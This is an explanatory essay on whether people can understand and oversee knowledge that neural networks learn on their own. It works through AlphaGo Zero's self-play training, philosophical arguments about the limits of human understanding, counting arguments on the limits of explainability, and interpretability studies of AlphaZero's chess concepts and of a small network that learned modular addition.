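# Whether humans can understand and oversee knowledge that machines acquire without human-directed design

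## What does it mean for a machine to acquire knowledge on its own?

In October 2017, DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers gave it the rules but no records of games between people, and it began by placing stones at random. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of playing against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo, the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

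By then the program had knowledge that a beginner lacks, and nobody had written it in. Machine-acquired knowledge is what a system can reliably do or predict because of its training, where no person supplied the rule. Chess programs also have such knowledge, as do the language models behind chatbots and the networks that read medical scans. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far people can understand it, and about what happens to human oversight if they can't. Knowing how machines acquire this knowledge makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

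### From a won game to a changed weight

A neural network is a very long formula. Numbers go in, the network multiplies and adds them through many layers, and other numbers come out. The multipliers are its weights, and to train a network is to adjust them. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, written p, and a single number v, which estimates whether the player to move will win. With random weights both outputs are worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop that improves them, a form of self-play (training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, without human examples):

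1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far, and ends with the network's estimate of the position it reaches.
2. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move. These counts, turned into probabilities π, usually pick out stronger moves than the network's first guess p, because they take account of what happens later.
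3. The game ends and the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game now gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them it takes over, and the loop starts again with better games.

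Step 4 is where the knowledge enters. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search went on to select often. The third, in which θ stands for all the weights and c is a small constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. If the network gives a move a 5% chance and half of the search's simulations then go to that move, the second term is high. A procedure called gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network then gives the move more than 5% in that position, and probably in similar positions, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

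Winning and losing give a crude training signal, because a blunder in a won game gets the same +1 as a brilliant move. Over the 4.9 million games of the three-day run, these scoring errors largely cancel out, and the weights end up encoding whatever tends to go with winning.

Language models learn by a version of the same step, without the game. Their training data is text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. This is the second term of the formula above, with the actual next token in place of the moves the search favoured. Silver and colleagues trained a second Go network the same way, to predict the moves of human experts. The training code contains no rule that English verbs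 agree with their subjects, but weights that capture this regularity predict text better, so training moves towards them. Developers usually add a stage of trial and error afterwards, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives the model something like wins and losses to learn from.

### What people still supply

The phrase "without human knowledge" is a slight exaggeration, and Silver and colleagues list the exceptions. They supplied the rules, including a scoring method suited to a computer. They arranged the input as a 19 × 19 grid to match the board, and they used the fact that a Go position keeps its value under rotation and reflection. They also chose the objective, borrowed the network's design from image recognition, and tuned the search settings. But none of this was advice about where to place a stone. They even left out the standard advice, included in all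 earlier programs, to avoid filling in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

Programmers would have had difficulty supplying much more. They had written usable rules of thumb for judging chess positions, but no scientist managed to find successful ones for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It was slow to master ladders, long running captures that human beginners learn almost at once. The network trained on experts' moves predicted human moves better, yet AlphaGo Zero played better than that network within a day of training. Silver and colleagues suggested that the self-taught program may be learning a strategy different in kind from the human one.

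Machines acquire knowledge on their own to different degrees. AlphaGo Zero is near the high end, and a language model is lower. Its designers choose the objective and the architecture, as DeepMind did, but the data consists largely of sentences that people wrote. When a model completes "the capital of France is", it uses a fact that people supplied many times. It can also pick up a regularity of usage that no grammarian has written down, by learning the rule from examples that people supplied.

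### Whether it deserves the name

Philosophers have long argued about whether being right is enough for knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who has never travelled the road to Larissa but has a correct opinion about which way it goes. He will guide travellers as well as someone who knows the way. Socrates suggests that he lacks an understanding of why his opinion is correct, which would keep him from losing that opinion. Many philosophers have followed Plato in requiring that a knower be able to justify what he believes. Others, called reliabilists, think a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can say nothing about that process.

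AlphaGo Zero easily passes the second test, at least for Go. It can't take the first, because it outputs only move probabilities and an estimate of who will win.

The American writer David Weinberger thought that knowledge machines acquire on their own should unsettle people. His *Alien knowledge* (2017), which announced a long essay on the subject, says that "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it." In the essay, quoted at length in Clark's *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (2017), he called the justification behind a computer's conclusions "alien" to the human kind. He didn't mean it was worse, since machines can build models as large as the facts require, while people have to simplify, so the machines might be nearer the truth. But he worried that people can't give a justification for these conclusions, so either the conclusions aren't knowledge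 or Plato's account, in which knowledge requires such a justification, is wrong.

Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the publishing company O'Reilly Media, answered this line of thought by saying that he doesn't know how he catches a ball either. Weinberger reports the reply and responds to it in KMWorld's *Deep learning and ignorance*. The idea behind it is older. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous the idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully state. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Experts have a great deal of this knowledge. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the mathematician Stéphane Mallat says that a doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, but it takes twenty years to make a good doctor because the information isn't all in books.

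Weinberger acknowledged that people could catch a ball perfectly well before anyone told them the trick is to keep it in the centre of their field of vision. He also accepted that most of what anyone knows rests on sources they have never checked. But he argued that when a piece of shared human knowledge matters enough, somebody can trace the authorities and redo the tests, which may be impossible with a deep network.

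O'Reilly seems to be right that an inability to give reasons doesn't by itself disqualify anything as knowledge, or people would know very little. But his example of catching a ball is an easy case, because anyone can see when someone misses. Go is similar, and Weinberger accepts that AlphaGo works because it keeps winning. He is less comfortable with a network that helps choose whom to hire, where there is no clear measure of whether it chose well. A good part of the dispute is therefore about checking. Weinberger may have been too gloomy about checking machines, since an engineer can copy a network, give it any input, and record every number it computes, which nobody can do with a human brain. But this doesn't settle whether people can turn such records into reasons.

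Reliability has also failed in a real case. In 1991 a graduate student named Pomerleau trained a network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. It did well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American, he found out only after long testing with different images that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went. Before the bridge, a reliabilist had every reason to say that the network knew how to follow a road, and perhaps it did wherever there was grass. But a system succeeds only over some range of conditions, and a person who doesn't know what the success depends on can't tell where that range ends. This is the best reason for wanting more than a good record, even if a good record is enough to count as knowledge.

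### One move, four achievements

The question "Do people understand what the machine knows?" combines several questions that can have different answers. Move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is a useful example because it is a strong move that people have examined closely. The move doesn't come from self-play alone, because this older program had trained on some 30 million human moves before it turned to self-play.

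AlphaGo's engineers have partly located what produced Move 37. One of the program's networks imitated strong human players, and *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that the often repeated 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move is that network's estimate. Imitation therefore can't have recommended the move, so the search must have raised it because of the positions it led to. This identifies the component responsible, but not the representation involved, meaning the pattern of numbers inside a network that stands for some feature of its input, such as a group of stones in danger. Representations are harder to find because training spreads what a network learns across many connections instead of storing each item in its own place. Some of the skill also comes from the search rather than the network. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three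 games in four, AlphaGo Zero's network rates 3,055 without search, and the program rates 5,185 with it.

People call this kind of difficulty opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant steps, and it can be opaque even if its design is public and simple. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method, and one of its engineers, whom Dean quotes, called it "really a very, very simple program". The engineers could read every multiplication behind Move 37 but could not tell from them why the stone belonged there.

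**Verifying** the move means establishing that it is correct, and this doesn't require understanding it. Professional commentators at first took Move 37 for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, writes Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with a duller move. A strict check would have to follow every possible continuation, and Dean puts the tree for a whole game at roughly 10^360 positions. What people can do is have strong programs play on from the position many times, with Move 37 and with its rivals, and count the wins. The result is a matter of statistics, and it relies on other machines. (Mathematics allows something stricter, since a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof.)

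The move is easy to describe. It was a "shoulder hit", which ITPro explains as a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to reduce his territory. Any competent player could have described it this way when it was played, including the commentators who thought it was an error. The description is accurate, but it fits many bad moves equally well.

**Understanding** something means grasping why it holds, which a person can show by applying it correctly in new cases. A player who understood Move 37 could say what change elsewhere on the board would make it a bad move, and could find a similar move in another game without a program suggesting it. Researchers have since tested chess grandmasters in a similar way, using concepts taken from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

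Playing the way a program plays is weaker evidence of understanding, because a player can reach a high rate of matching moves by memory alone, and memory helps least in unfamiliar positions. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, spends more than ten hours a day with Go programs, and his moves match their suggestions 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). In July 2026 he played the program KataGo with a two-stone head start and lost. He met an unfamiliar move almost at once and said afterwards that it had undone all his preparation. One loss proves little, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a better result for humans.

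## Could some machine knowledge be beyond human understanding in principle?

Shin Jin-seo's loss to KataGo shows that an excellent player can fail to follow a program, but not whether he could have followed it with ten more years of practice or a better teacher. Some philosophers have defended a much stronger claim, that humans could never understand certain truths, however long they tried. If this is right and machines can learn such truths, no amount of research on explaining machines will make those truths understandable to us. Other philosophers think the idea of a truth that people could never understand is incoherent.

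Most of these arguments are older than deep learning and were about consciousness, translation or physics. An argument can be good for its original subject and still not apply to a trained network, so both points are worth checking.

### Minds with a ceiling

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known example in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats find their way by echolocation, and a person can learn the physics and anatomy involved without knowing what it is like for the bat. Nagel argued that only creatures with a similar enough point of view can understand facts about experience. He concluded more generally that there may be facts humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because their makeup doesn't let them form the concepts. He added that intelligent bats would have the same difficulty understanding human experience.

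Nagel's bat is a poor model for a Go program. His example depends on the bat's experience, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned which moves tend to win, which doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. The only part of his argument that still applies is the general possibility that a mind's structure might limit the concepts it can form.

In 1989, the British philosopher Colin McGinn named this possibility cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property, he wrote, if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. His example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He thought that this property exists and is perfectly natural. But he argued that people know their experiences only through introspection and brains only through perception, and that no concept built from either source would capture the link between the two.

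Maarten Boudry, a critic of the view that some knowledge is beyond human understanding, describes the usual comparison used to support it: a dog will never understand prime numbers or polyphonic music, so there are bound to be mysteries for people too. This is a decent reason to think human minds have some limit, since brains are products of evolution and it would be lucky if ours were the first kind without one. But the comparison is a weak guide to where that limit is. Unlike dogs, people write, build instruments, teach each other algebra and wonder about primes. People who can ask why a network ranks one move above another already have some of the concepts they need to understand the answer.

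Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two ways of failing to grasp something. He wants to show that people cannot reach the true theory at all, but in their view his reasons support at most a psychological limit, which is compatible with having the theory. For example, nobody can picture an electron that has no definite position, but physicists wrote down the theory of quantum mechanics, teach it to undergraduates and use it to build lasers. A network's knowledge could likewise be impossible to picture but still possible to state and use.

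McGinn's argument also fails for a neural network, because it relied on people's lack of access to the link between brain and experience, whereas engineers can inspect every number in a network. A defender of cognitive closure would have to claim that some pattern in those numbers corresponds to a feature of Go positions that no human could learn to recognise, however it was taught. Failed attempts to teach the feature could make this claim more likely but could never prove it, since a later attempt might succeed, and one success would refute the claim for that feature.

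### Opaque by nature

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulation, defined this limit in a 2009 article. He called a process *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know every step that bears on whether its result is right.

A network like AlphaGo Zero's might meet this definition, because the search behind a single move involves far more multiplications than any person could check. If every multiplication is a relevant element, the choice of a move is essentially opaque to every human.

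The problem with this definition is the word "relevant". By this standard, a computer's sum of a billion numbers is also essentially opaque, yet anyone who can add understands why the total is right. Nobody can follow every molecule in a balloon, but people understand why it shrinks in the cold because temperature and pressure summarise what matters about the molecules. Whether a network is essentially opaque therefore depends on whether its multiplications can be summarised in a similar way, which a definition can't determine.

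Humphreys's definition is also about the process, and a person may care more about the result. A player could understand why Move 37 was good while knowing nothing about how AlphaGo arrived at it, just as teachers understand their pupils' proofs without knowing anything about the pupils' neurons.

Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, gives a reason to doubt that a humanly usable summary exists. Her example is the recognition of a handwritten zero. A person might see an upright oval. A network trained on thousands of scans detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, in the form of matrices of numbers, and she holds that no human would or could have picked out these patterns. She calls the two kinds of abstraction incommensurable, which means that they have no common standard of comparison. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had introduced the word into the philosophy of science in 1962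 to describe successive scientific theories. Her reasoning comes down to this:

1. Two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common.
2. People and computing machines have no experience in common.
3. So people and machines cannot share abstractions.

The first premise looks false if "experience" means conscious experience. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox as an infant, lectured on optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. He had no memory of colour or light, but he understood refraction better than his students. If "experience" instead means contact with the same things, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, because the person and the network have been shown the same scans of zeros. Language models have even more in common with people, since they train on human writing. The argument seems to need "experience" to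 mean something different in each premise.

Fazi qualifies this argument. She writes that people have no adequate representations of these abstractions "at present", and she allows comparisons between human and machine thinking as long as nobody takes them to be complete. She also reports Kuhn's point that a term with no equivalent in another language can still be interpreted, which weakens her conclusion. Modern chemistry has no word that means what "phlogiston" meant to eighteenth-century chemists, but historians learn to use the word by reading how those chemists used it. Similarly, even if nobody can translate a network's abstractions, people might learn them from enough examples of how the network applies them.

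### Is everything within reach?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued against the idea of incommensurable schemes. He assumed that having a set of concepts goes together with having a language, and that two sets of concepts differ where their languages cannot be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which people cannot translate. Davidson argued that we understand truth through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Without translation, in his view, we cannot make sense of the claim that the alien sentences are true.

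He treated partial failures of translation separately. An interpreter can identify a disagreement with a speaker only by assuming that the two agree about a great deal else. When they seem to differ, the interpreter can always attribute this to different opinions, and never has clear evidence of different concepts.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replied that some people have a permanent mental age of nine and will never understand Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. He then imagined a world with only such people in it. The equations would still be true there, although nobody could translate them into anything the inhabitants understood. A nine-year-old Davidson in that world could give the same argument as the real one, and he would be mistaken. Nagel seems to be right on this point, since it is hard to see why the argument should become sound when adults give it.

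Davidson's argument also has difficulty with networks such as AlphaGo Zero, which has no language. Davidson held that creatures without language have no thoughts, so he would probably have said that the program contains only a mechanism, not an alien scheme. That may be correct, but it doesn't help explain why a move works.

Part of Davidson's argument survives. To justify saying that a pattern inside a network is a representation rather than noise, people have to connect it to things they can already identify, such as the positions that set it off or the moves that follow. An interpreter therefore always has somewhere to start, but Davidson gives no reason to think that they will always reach a full interpretation.

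The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that any being can understand. He starts from a result in the theory of computation that a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch takes thinking to be a kind of computation, and a person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand. He concludes that no machine or alien can think in a way that people can't. They can differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools.

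The computer science here is sound, but the step from carrying out a program to understanding what it does is weak. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the gap with a thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Someone who worked through AlphaGo Zero's program with a pencil would play superb Go in the same way, though slowly, since a billion multiplications at one per second take about 32 years. Without the program, that person might play no better than before.

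Deutsch would presumably answer that people can do more than follow rules, because they can also come up with new explanations. They plainly can, but then the universality of computers no longer supports his claim. The claim requires that a human mind can *acquire* any understanding, which doesn't follow from the fact that a person with a pencil can *run* any program.

He also argues that calling part of the world inexplicable is no better than appealing to the supernatural. McGinn can accept this, because he thinks consciousness has a natural explanation and denies only that humans can grasp it.

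The historical record supports Deutsch's claim better. Mathematicians learned to work with imaginary numbers and infinite-dimensional spaces, which must once have looked like good candidates for closure. This record makes his claim reasonable but doesn't prove it.

### More properties than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) examine mathematically whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They begin by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

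At any point in its computation, a network has an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Pierucci and colleagues idealise the set of possible states as infinite. They count any collection of states as a property, however arbitrary. For example, the states in which the network is about to refuse a request form one property. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can number all such strings by listing those of one symbol first, then those of two, and so on.

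The mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal argument produces a property that no string on the list describes. It uses an endless sequence of different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The new property includes s₁ if the first description on the list doesn't cover it, and excludes s₁ if it does. The same rule applies to s₂ and the second description, and so on down the list. The new property therefore differs from every description on at least one state. Whatever meanings people give their strings, nearly all properties will have no description.

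The proof that nearly all of a model's properties have no finite description is sound, but it applies to almost anything. A mercury thermometer, idealised in the same way, has infinitely many possible readings, so nearly all of its properties have no finite description either, yet humans can understand thermometers. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish properties from representations. The proof doesn't cover representations, which must track some regularity and play a part in what the model computes.

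Any distinction that a trained model's later layers draw between the states of an earlier layer has a finite description. The model is a finite program that works with numbers of limited precision, and its later layers draw the distinction using weights stored in a file. That file, together with the program that runs it, is the description.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) note that functions in general outnumber finite explanations, so explaining them all is trivially impossible. They consider only functions that a computer can carry out, because AI systems run on computers. Each of these functions has a finite program.

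Pierucci and colleagues grant that a real network has a finite number N of states and therefore 2^N properties, each of which a person could in principle describe by listing the states that have it. They call it an empirical question whether trained models contain representations beyond human concepts. Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature inside a model responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical cadence that avoids the expected final chord, and to a branch late in a computer program that changes the result. A person would say that each case overturns an expectation, but the model's distinction might be more exact, and people might have no word for it.

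Having no word for something is a weak limit, though, because people can learn new words, as they did with "entropy" in the 1860s. Pierucci and colleagues describe distinctions missing from "the human conceptual repertoire", which could mean the concepts people have now or all the concepts they could ever acquire. The cardinality argument doesn't show that real models make distinctions that are missing in either sense. Studies that look for unfamiliar concepts inside networks mostly address the first sense.

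### More functions than short descriptions

A finite description can still be much too long to use, and a simple count shows how common this is.

A table with 2^n rows, one for each combination of inputs, completely describes what a machine with n yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output does. Each row records the output as 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) ways to fill in the table, and each way is a different function. With two inputs there are 4 rows and 16 possible functions, and with three there are 8 rows and 256 functions.

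The descriptions can be counted by writing them as strings of bits. There is one string of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on, for a total of 2^(k+1) − 1 strings up to length k. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also uses this count. Each string describes at most one function.

A function with 20 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output can be written as a table of 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions of a million bits or less, so fewer than one function in 2^48,575 (a number with more than 14,000 digits) has a description that short. Almost every such function therefore needs about a million bits, roughly as many as writing out the table row by row. Changing the description language wouldn't help, because every language has equally few short strings.

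This argument is more serious than the one about infinite sets because it applies to finite machines. But almost all the functions it counts are ones no machine could learn. The entries in a typical table have no more pattern than a series of coin tosses. A network could memorise the whole table, but if it had seen only half the rows, it would do no better than chance on the other half.

A network that succeeds on new cases must have learned some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. In Suzuki and Wang's example, the string 01 repeated a million times is very long, but a one-line program can write it out. A patternless table contains nothing for a person to understand, because no explanation exists, for people or machines, of why row 731, for example, contains a 1.

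A description can be short and complete without giving anyone understanding. The rules of Go, the training program and the starting value of the random-number generator would be enough to reproduce the millions of weights in AlphaGo Zero's network, provided that the hardware did everything in the same order. But a Go player would have to repeat the whole training to get anything out of that description. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Charles Bennett used the term "logical depth" for roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. AlphaGo Zero's weights are deep in this sense. For a language model, even the description is long, because it has to include the training text.

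The reply from compression also doesn't establish how much shorter the description gets. A regularity might shrink a table from a trillion bits to a billion, which is still too much for anyone to take in.

Rao tries to set limits on this using algorithmic information theory, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He proves that any explanation much shorter than the shortest complete program for a model must disagree with the model on some input. This is true almost by definition, since an explanation that agreed on every input would itself be a shorter complete program. The disagreement might also occur on only one input in a billion, and most people would accept an explanation that accurate.

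Rao also has a more hopeful result, based on the fact that real data usually fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs. In his example, the data has 1,000 dimensions but lies close to a 10-dimensional surface. Suppose the model's output changes smoothly from point to point, and an explanation divides each dimension into ten parts and gives one value for each cell. The full space would need 10^1,000 cells, while the surface would need about 10^10. That still leaves ten billion cells to read, but it is an upper limit, and an explanation that used more of the model's structure could be much shorter.

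Suzuki and Wang ask for more than Rao does. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could recover from it the exact probability of every possible answer. For a question x with the right answer y, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2·log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and ℓ is the length in bits of a faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the answer, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the question. A computer can use a faithful explanation to work out the probability the model gives to each answer. Singling out the right answer then takes only about −log Q(y|x) more bits, which is few if the model is good. The explanation and those extra bits together form a program for the answer, so their total length,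 up to the constant c, can't be less than C(y|x).

They conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, an explanation short enough for people to understand, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the model. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

The inequality is a weak constraint when applied to a single answer. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the answer's own length. An answer of 1,000 words takes about 32,000 bits to store, so the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that. Anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of the same length. For one move in a game of Go, the minimum length the inequality sets for an explanation is trivial.

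The reasoning has more force for a single explanation of the whole model. If we treat a long series of questions as one big question, the explanation appears in the sum only once and has to make up the shortfall on all the answers together. Nobody knows how large the shortfall is for a real language model. Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity in practice. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program could do a language model's work, and they base it on how long people tried to generate good text before large models existed.

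Complete faithfulness is also a far stricter standard than people apply to explanations elsewhere. Nobody has a completely faithful explanation of the weather or of a sick patient, but meteorologists and doctors understand a good deal about both. The theorem does not rule out partial explanations of this kind, and Suzuki and Wang want researchers to work on them.

### "No human could" and "no human has the time"

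Suzuki and Wang also estimate that a person reading 238 words of English a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the table for a function with 20 inputs would take a little over two hours. It would take about three months with 30 inputs and more than 270 years with 40. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, comes to 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, and would take 14 years to read. People can memorize far less than they can read. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

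These limits of time and memory differ from the limit McGinn had in mind. If people are cognitively closed to a property, a person with unlimited time and paper and excellent teachers would still not grasp it. A limit of time changes with circumstances. For example, fourteen people could read the 7-billion-weight model in a year, though each would read only a small part of it. Mathematicians are in a similar position with a machine-checked proof of 17 million lines.

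Humphreys and Deutsch disagree less than they appear to. Humphreys asks what is possible given a person's nature, and he can count a human lifespan as part of that nature, while Deutsch treats speed and memory as things people can add to. Both can accept that no one will ever check every multiplication behind a machine's move in Go, but that a person who lived long enough could.

New concepts can also reduce the time people need to understand something, often by a lot. Multiplying large numbers in Roman numerals took a specialist with a counting board, but children now do it on paper because they have a better notation. Similarly, temperature summarizes the motion of the molecules in the balloon, so nobody has to track each one. Nobody can say in advance whether a network's billions of weights can be summarized as well.

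No one has shown whether people with unlimited time could understand everything a trained network knows. In practice, nobody has time to read the weights. For a doctor with ten minutes to decide on a treatment, it may make little difference whether she lacks the time to understand what a network knows or could never understand it. The difference matters more to researchers. If the obstacle is closure, meaning that the knowledge is beyond human understanding in principle, their search for better explanations will fail whatever they try. If the obstacle is time, every good summary they find will reduce it.

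## How far do the concepts machines form match human ones?

A network is easier to summarise if it already sorts its inputs the way people do. If some of the numbers inside a chess network track king safety, a player can describe them with an existing term, whereas a concept with no name would first need new vocabulary. Researchers have examined many networks to see whether their concepts match human ones. One of their main tools is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal numbers.

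### Reading a concept off the numbers

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on the chess version of AlphaZero, which had learned entirely by self-play. Each of the 20 layers they studied turns a position into 16,384 numbers. Call this list z. A linear probe estimates the value of a concept, such as how freely the pieces can move, by giving each number a weight and adding up:

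g(z) = w·z + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers computed the concept's true value c for up to 100,000 positions from human games, then chose the weights that made the average of (c − g(z))² small. They added a penalty for the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to manage with a small part of the layer. They then scored it on positions it had not seen:

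r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

The symbol c̄ stands for the concept's average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The probe has to be simple because the board position determines every one of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could compute them all from the raw board. Its score would then reflect the probe's own ability. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same simple probe on the raw board, and also tested whether it could predict random numbers. If the probe does much better on an inner layer than on the board, the network has at least partly computed the concept.

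But a probe can score well even if the network doesn't use the concept, or contains only something that usually goes with it. Pomerleau's driving network was following the grass, yet it would probably have done well on a probe for the direction of the road. A poor score is also ambiguous, because a probe can miss information that the network contains. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of numbers, one for each square, that marks where the opponent's queen can be captured. A probe restricted to a few weights would cover only the squares where queens are most often in danger, so it would score below 1.

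### What the chess network had learned

Some of the concepts came from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written down what makes a position good. The researchers coded another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

Probes could detect many of these concepts in the network from around 32,000 of its million training steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was looking at least one move ahead before any search began. When the researchers predicted the network's own evaluation from human concepts, the balance of pieces mattered from about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility from about 32,000. The values the network implicitly gave to the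 pieces settled near those in beginners' books.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between versions of the program from different stages of training, before he saw any of these measurements. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude idea of what pieces are worth, the one at 32,000 had a solid one, and the one at 64,000 understood king safety better. His account agrees well with the probes.

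In other places the fit was poor. Several pawn concepts had low scores throughout, perhaps because there are so many pawns that the penalty on weights affects them most. Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to read in early layers and harder to read in later ones, so the network may use it for an intermediate step. In 12 of the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's score, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for it. This mismatch is real but easy for a chess player to understand.

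AlphaZero also arrived at these concepts differently from people. Nearly all recorded games before 1800 open by pushing the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choices over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves equally likely and narrowed them down.

The study's main result has held up for five years, but it concerns the overlap between human and machine concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked mostly for concepts that chess players already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games.

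### Addition on a circle

Probes test one concept at a time. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a much more complete account of a very small network, describing the network's whole method step by step.

Their network learned to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 comes to 150, and going once round the clock leaves 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing told it that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and ended up with a method that gets nearly all the others right:

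1. It places each number a on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This adds the two angles, and a full turn of the circle takes care of the subtraction of 113.
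3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals 1 when c is right.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency isn't enough in practice, because whatever k is, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With k = 1, that wrong answer is the number next to the right one. But the wrong answers that score this high differ from one frequency to another. If the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the number next to it gets about −2.

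Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the network relies on these five frequencies and little else.

They also learned when the method appeared. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the trigonometric method, but its performance on new pairs barely changed. Performance jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that the network learned the method thousands of passes later than it did.

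The network's concepts matched human mathematics, though people don't use trigonometric identities to add numbers as the network did. Mathematicians have known these identities for centuries, and Nanda could recognise the method because he knew them.

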